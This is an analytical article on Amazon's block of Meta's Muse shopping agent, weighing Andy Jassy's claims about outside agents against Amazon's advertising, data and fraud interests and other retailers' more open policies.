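| 17 November 2026 | A customer experience that was not yet good enough | Amazon had never ruled it out, was talking to each company and wanted a fair exchange of value |

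The conditions barely changed in a year. The criticism became more general, at least in the remarks that Constantin and Herrera report. The agents changed more than the conditions or the criticism did.

A chatbot that recommends products from a stored copy of a web page can easily quote an old price. Muse opens the live page in its own browser. If the user has shared an Amazon login, it should see the current price, the delivery estimate for the user's address and past orders. It may still misread them, but the design at least partly addresses each of Jassy's complaints from 2025. Amazon now objects to the access this requires, because Muse stores logins and reads account data.

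Amazon also seems to have known of a safer remedy. Modern Retail cites a June 2025 report by The Information that Amazon was exploring acting as an intermediary between its store and outside agents, so that customers who used them would get accurate prices, stock levels and delivery information, all of which Amazon has. The agents gave wrong prices partly through their own fault and partly because they had no approved way to get the right ones.

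The following year, Amazon made deals with AI companies in other parts of its business. Its third-quarter release lists new agreements that its cloud division signed with OpenAI and Meta. On 23 September 2026, three days after it began to block Muse, Amazon announced a plugin that lets merchants bring their Amazon sales data into outside AI tools, with a test version for Anthropic's Claude (Westmoreland (2026), in *Amazon gives sellers an even smarter Seller Assistant and a new plugin*). Amazon can evidently build an approved connection to another company's AI when it wants to. This was an easier case, though, because a merchant who checks stock levels through Claude doesn't skip any ads meant for shoppers.

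### Why so few people shop through outside agents

Jassy was right that few people shop through agents. Agents placed about one in 6,150 Black Friday orders and make up less than 1% of the traffic to retailers' websites. His explanation, that the experience isn't good enough, is harder to establish because several other things keep the numbers down.

Amazon is one of the shops that turn agents away. Modern Retail reported that visits from ChatGPT to Amazon fell by nearly 18% in August 2025 from the month before, after Amazon blocked more AI agents. Two months later, Jassy told analysts that outside agents accounted for only a very small part of the visits that search engines and similar services sent to Amazon. That share would probably have been very small even without the blocking, but low use of agents at a shop that turns them away is weak evidence of how good they are.

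Amazon's refusals can't fully explain why agents' orders are rare, because they are also rare at other shops, including ones that accept them. This supports Jassy's view to some extent, since agents might have a larger share at those shops if they were already much more convenient. But Muse was only seven weeks old when Jassy spoke, and many people don't trust any AI with their money, so the low share may partly reflect shoppers who have never tried an agent rather than shoppers who found the experience poor.

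Agents' orders also rose about 16-fold on Forter's network between early September and late November, which is hard to explain if their service is simply bad. But bad products can grow quickly while they are new, so counting the people who use an agent for a second and third purchase would test Jassy's explanation far better than counting orders.

Amazon's own figures aren't good evidence of the assistant's quality either. Alexa for Shopping's place in the search bar helps to explain its 400 million users, and the 50% higher spending per order could be because people who already spend more are more likely to use it.

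### Convenient for which purchase?

In his second claim, Jassy compares using an agent with going directly to a retailer to research a product or order it with one click. He is probably right about repeat orders, which take a few seconds in the retailer's app, so an outside agent is unlikely to save much time. At a conference in November, he described a customer telling the app to buy the deodorant they always use. The app already has the past order, address and payment details it needs to complete the purchase. With Muse, the customer would have to send a message, wait for the agent to work through a website and then approve the payment.

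Speed matters less for a purchase that would otherwise take an evening. Someone might want a pushchair from any shop that is under $300 and folds small enough for a particular car. Searching three retailers means three searches, three sets of reviews and possibly three accounts. An agent that did all of this while its user made dinner would be more convenient, even if it took an hour.

Jassy made a similar distinction in 2025. He said that people who know what they want have few better options than Amazon, but that a shop with a human salesperson still has some advantages for people who don't. He expected AI to remove those advantages by helping customers narrow down their choices. This is a good argument for AI assistants in general, but not specifically for the store's own assistant.

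For the pushchair, Amazon's assistant can choose from a wide range of products in Amazon's own store and, through Shop Direct, from some other merchants' goods. Muse can visit Walmart and Best Buy but not Amazon. A shopper who wants the best offer across all of these shops can't get it from either assistant alone, and Amazon's block is a large part of the reason.

### What a fair test would measure

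Constantin and Herrera report no test results from Jassy to support his remark that the experience is "still not great". He might be relying on internal data, since Amazon can see returns, complaints and abandoned baskets in its own store, but Amazon had little chance to gather such data on Muse before the block.

To test the claim fairly, an independent tester could give both assistants the same shopping tasks, from refilling a particular shampoo to finding a gift for a nine-year-old who likes fossils. For each task, the tester would compare the price and delivery date the assistant quoted with the price at checkout and the actual delivery date. People who didn't know which assistant had chosen a product could judge whether it met the request. The tester would also record whether the order went through, how often a person had to step in and whether the same shop sold a cheaper equivalent.

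The tasks would need to include both repeat orders and open-ended searches, because a test of only Amazon reorders would favour Amazon's assistant and a test of only comparisons between shops would favour Muse. The tester's choice between new accounts and accounts with years of orders would also matter, because a new account would remove the advantage that Jassy stresses most.

Amazon's block complicates any such comparison. In a hypothetical test, Muse gets 50 tasks at Amazon and 50 at shops that accept it. It completes none at Amazon, because of the pop-up notice, and 45 at the other shops. Its overall completion rate is 45%, half the 90% that Alexa for Shopping achieves in its own store, even though Muse also reached 90% at the shops that accept it. Muse would still be useless to a shopper who buys everything at Amazon, but the 45% would be a badly misleading measure of how well Meta built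 it.

The experiments by Fang and colleagues can't show whether a platform's own assistant or an outside agent serves shoppers better, because they tested only a platform's own tools.

### What Amazon knows about its customers

The strongest part of Jassy's argument is about purchase history. Alexa for Shopping can find out which printer someone owns and suggest ink that fits. Amazon's shopping tools also draw on a customer profile called "About You", according to *亚马逊不排除放行外部AI购物智能体，前提是带来优质用户体验* (2026), from the Chinese technology news site IT之家. An outside agent that starts without any of this information has to ask more questions or guess.

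Amazon has less of an advantage on the other two items on Jassy's list, because people can give Muse an address once and it can pay through Stripe's digital wallet. Amazon's remaining advantage is mainly that its customers saved their addresses and payment details years ago.

Even Amazon's advantage in purchase history comes partly from blocking outside agents. Customers can open their list of past orders and read it to anyone, but if they send Muse to read it, Amazon calls this scraping and blocks the agent. Jassy criticised outside agents in 2025 for lacking shopping history, but only Amazon can properly fix that. It could offer a permission screen that lets customers share past orders with an agent but not, say, payment details.

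Amazon has some good reasons to be careful with this data. A list of orders can reveal a pregnancy, an illness or a present hidden from somebody in the same house, and a customer might agree to share it without thinking about that. Once the data is on another company's servers, Amazon can't protect it or delete it. But these reasons support clear consent and narrow access, and they also apply to Amazon's own assistant, which may use what people say to a speaker at home.

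Amazon also has much less information about what its customers buy elsewhere, so Alexa for Shopping has incomplete information about someone who gets groceries at Walmart and shoes from the maker's website. Muse can connect to a user's calendar and email, Herrera notes, and email often contains receipts from many shops. An agent that used those receipts well might have a fuller record of a person's shopping than any single retailer. It would also hold a more sensitive collection of data, which some people will reasonably refuse to give to Meta.

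### How an outside agent gets around the ads

A person who searches Amazon for a coffee grinder sees sponsored listings, which sellers pay for, among the results. When Muse does the searching, its browser may load the same page, but the customer sees only a message recommending a grinder. If sellers notice that a growing share of their ads is shown only to software, they will probably pay less for them.

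Amazon has a lot of advertising revenue at stake. Its net sales from advertising were $19.64 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up 11% from a year earlier, according to Xinhua's *Amazon Q3 net sales rise 12 pct, net income declines* (2026). That was nearly twice the $10.3 billion combined operating profit of the North American and international segments, which include the stores. Advertising has its own costs, and some of the revenue comes from video, where a shopping agent makes no difference. But Amazon's stores would be far less profitable without advertising.

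The 11% growth was below analysts' forecasts and half the 22% of a year earlier. MarketBeat's *Amazon.com Q1 2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026) shows that growth was still 22% in the first quarter of 2026. Jassy said that outside agents had not caused the weak quarter and that he expected growth to return to the high teens over the holidays.

He is almost certainly right about the cause. Muse was in the store for at most twelve days of the quarter, and one percentage point of ad growth was worth about $177 million. Muse had 2.5 million shoppers only by October, if at all, and even that many would each have had to cost Amazon about $70 in ad revenue to account for one point. That is around a third of the average Muse purchase, which is implausibly high.

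The timing of Prime Day better explains much of the slowdown. Its move to the second quarter in most large countries took about four percentage points off Amazon's total growth in the third. That is about $7.2 billion, or nearly 5% of what the two store segments had sold in the third quarter of the previous year. If advertising lost the same share, it would have grown by about 16% without the move. The true effect could be larger, because sellers have good reason to advertise heavily during a sale. The move explains less of the shortfall against forecasts, because analysts already knew when Prime Day had taken place.

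Outside agents could still threaten Amazon's advertising business in the long term. PYMNTS's *Amazon Positions Alexa for Shopping to Counter Third-Party Agents* (2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report from 1 November that agents could challenge Amazon's position both as the first place people go to shop and as a place for advertisers to reach them. Modern Retail had suspected in 2025 that Amazon was blocking bots to protect its ad business. Amazon may sincerely believe that outside agents give poor service, but it also has a large financial interest in that being true.

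### Ads inside Amazon's assistant

Amazon's own assistant also skips the usual page of results, but Amazon can put ads from sellers in its answers. Amazon's internal forecasts for Rufus included revenue from these ads.

This weakens the argument that the store's assistant serves shoppers best. The purchase history that helps it find suitable ink also helps it predict which advertised printer a customer is likely to buy. An ad can be useful, and a clearly labelled one does little harm, but a paid place in a short spoken or written recommendation could influence customers more than one on a page of forty products, because it leaves them less to compare. To judge how much this matters, one would need to know how often Alexa for Shopping recommends a sponsored product when a better or cheaper one is available.

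Meta, an advertising company, isn't a neutral adviser either. KSL's *Wall Street expects Meta's AI agent to shape into a new revenue* reports that investors are betting on Muse as a new source of income. Meta says it keeps the data on a user's virtual machine away from its advertising systems, but it could still later take commissions from shops or sell placement in Muse's suggestions. Amazon wants the customer to buy at Amazon, while Meta could come to prefer whichever shop pays it. A shopper who has both assistants can at least check one against the other.

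### The shops that let Muse in

*Amazon Blocked Meta's Shopping Bot, So Zuckerberg Cut A Deal* (Tiarsmith, 2026) reports that within days of the block, Zuckerberg announced a list of retail partners that didn't include Amazon. Herrera names Shopify, Walmart and Best Buy among the partners that welcome Muse. Walmart and Shopify had made deals with OpenAI the year before, so their openness to agents didn't begin as a response to Amazon.

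Herrera does not give the three companies' reasons, but their businesses suggest some. Shopify sells software to merchants who run their own online shops, so it does better when those merchants sell more, and it doesn't much matter whether a person or an agent does the shopping. IT之家 reports that Shopify has publicly embraced outside shopping agents.

Walmart is a large retailer with its own assistant, so its position is more like Amazon's. But Walmart can gain from outside agents in a way Amazon can't, because many people open Amazon out of habit and never see Walmart's price, while an agent that checks several shops will find it. Best Buy could benefit in the same way, since people often compare prices before buying a television or a laptop. While Amazon keeps Muse out, these shops may also pick up orders that Muse would otherwise have placed with Amazon.

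Walmart and Best Buy's decision to admit Muse is some evidence that the security problems are manageable, because both retailers also have to prevent fraud and deal with returns. But Muse has been available for only three months, and they may have been too optimistic. Their decision also doesn't prove that Muse gives good service, because a retailer that is behind Amazon may put up with a clumsy agent if it brings new customers.

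The home improvement chain Home Depot has taken a middle position. Its chief information officer told Business Insider that the company is willing to accept AI agents in its online store but wants them to identify themselves before shopping, according to IT之家. This addresses one of Amazon's main complaints without shutting out every agent.

Zuckerberg has been conciliatory in public. "Obviously, not everyone wants to be an early adopter," he said in remarks quoted by Herrera, adding that Meta would work with companies "on the terms that makes sense for them". His offer leaves room for a deal but doesn't address logins, identification or Jassy's criticism of the experience. He also assumes that Amazon is merely late. Amazon launched its own shopping agent well before Meta did, so it objects to other companies' agents, not to the technology.

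### Who pays when an agent gets it wrong

Amazon told reporters in September that its restriction helped to keep shopping safe, reliable and trustworthy. Mistakes by outside agents can create customer-service problems for Amazon. If Muse misreads a page and orders a 220-volt coffee grinder for a kitchen in Ohio, the customer will probably send it back to Amazon. Amazon pays to handle the return and may get a bad review, although neither it nor the seller made the mistake. If Muse misquotes a delivery date and a birthday present arrives late, the customer is more likely to blame the shop than the software.

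IT之家 says agents are creating problems for American retailers, including responsibility for failed orders, account security, verifying customers' identities and the loss of advertising. Fraud is particularly awkward because a shop's security system may treat a login from an unfamiliar data centre as a sign of a stolen password. If millions of legitimate purchases start to come from data centres, that sign becomes less useful.

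These reasons justify rules for outside agents, but they don't by themselves justify keeping every agent out until Amazon is satisfied with the experience. Amazon could instead require agents to identify themselves, offer them a connection that needs no stored password, and make the agent's company pay for returns that its software causes. If Meta refused some of these terms, Amazon's case for the block would be much stronger.

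Amazon's position is also awkward because it sends its own agent into other companies' shops. Jassy praised that service, Buy for Me, in the same 2025 answer in which he criticised outside agents. Merchants might raise the same questions about it, such as who handles a wrong order and who keeps the relationship with the customer. Thompson (2026) writes in *Amazon’s Shop Direct Strategy Could Reshape AI Shopping* that bringing outside merchants' catalogues to Amazon and Alexa raises questions about data rights, control and merchants' oversight. Amazon says a shop should be able to decide whether it takes part, so to be consistent it would have to make that choice easy for merchants too.

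### What analysts expect

Justin Post of Bank of America presented Muse as a test for Amazon in a research note the week of the October 2026 results, according to Constantin. On the call a year earlier, Post had asked about data-centre capacity and Amazon's AI chips, and only Blackledge had asked about shopping agents. By the following autumn, Jassy was reassuring investors about them, though these examples don't show what all analysts think.

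Investors want to know whether agents will reduce Amazon's sales or its advertising income, but the answer doesn't fully show how good Amazon's assistant is. Amazon might protect both by keeping Muse out while shoppers stay loyal to its delivery service and low prices, even if Muse would have helped them choose better products. Amazon could also let Muse in and lose some ad revenue, but leave its customers better off.

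Sky Canaves, a retail analyst at the research firm eMarketer, told Modern Retail in October 2025 that it was an open question where Amazon would go with partnerships. Canaves cited social media as a precedent. Amazon built a shopping feed called Inspire to compete with TikTok, closed it early in 2025, and now works with TikTok so that people can shop through Amazon's ads there.

The comparison suggests that Amazon will work with a rival when its own product fails. Alexa for Shopping has not failed, at least by number of users, so Amazon is under less pressure this time. The pressure could grow if customers start buying elsewhere because their agents can't access Amazon. Orders at Walmart and Best Buy would show that shift earlier than Alexa for Shopping's user count.

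### Jassy in November

At a conference held by the news company Semafor on 17 November 2026, Jassy said Amazon had never ruled out admitting outside agents, IT之家 reports. The agents would have to give customers a good experience, which he thought they did not yet do, and the two sides would need a fair exchange of value. Amazon was talking to each of the companies concerned. Jassy said every retailer should have the right to decide how it deals with AI agents.

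Amazon says it applies the same policy to all outside agents. Some users have reported trouble shopping at Amazon with OpenAI's Dots and another agent, Instinct, according to IT之家. These reports make it more likely that Amazon restricts agents other than Meta's, although an agent can also get stuck on a website that hasn't blocked it.

In October, Jassy had predicted only which agent people would use at Amazon. In November, he said more broadly that he expected people to shop with AI mainly by having it work with the retailers they already like. On this view, a person would ask Amazon for deodorant and a hardware shop for paint, and would have less use for a single agent that shops everywhere.

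Amazon also has a commercial interest in that future. In June 2026, it began offering its AI shopping technology to other retailers to help them launch their own assistants faster, starting with the fashion brand Kate Spade (Walk-Morris (2026), in *Amazon offers AI agent tech to other retailers*). Amazon can sell these tools if every shop wants its own assistant, but Meta and OpenAI are better placed if people prefer a single agent for all their shopping.

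Jassy may still prove right, because people are often loyal to shops and a store's own assistant has advantages for routine orders. But his two conditions for outside agents conflict. An agent needs live prices, delivery dates and order history to give Amazon's customers a good experience, and Amazon decides whether it gets them. As long as Amazon withholds that data, it can keep saying that the experience isn't good enough.
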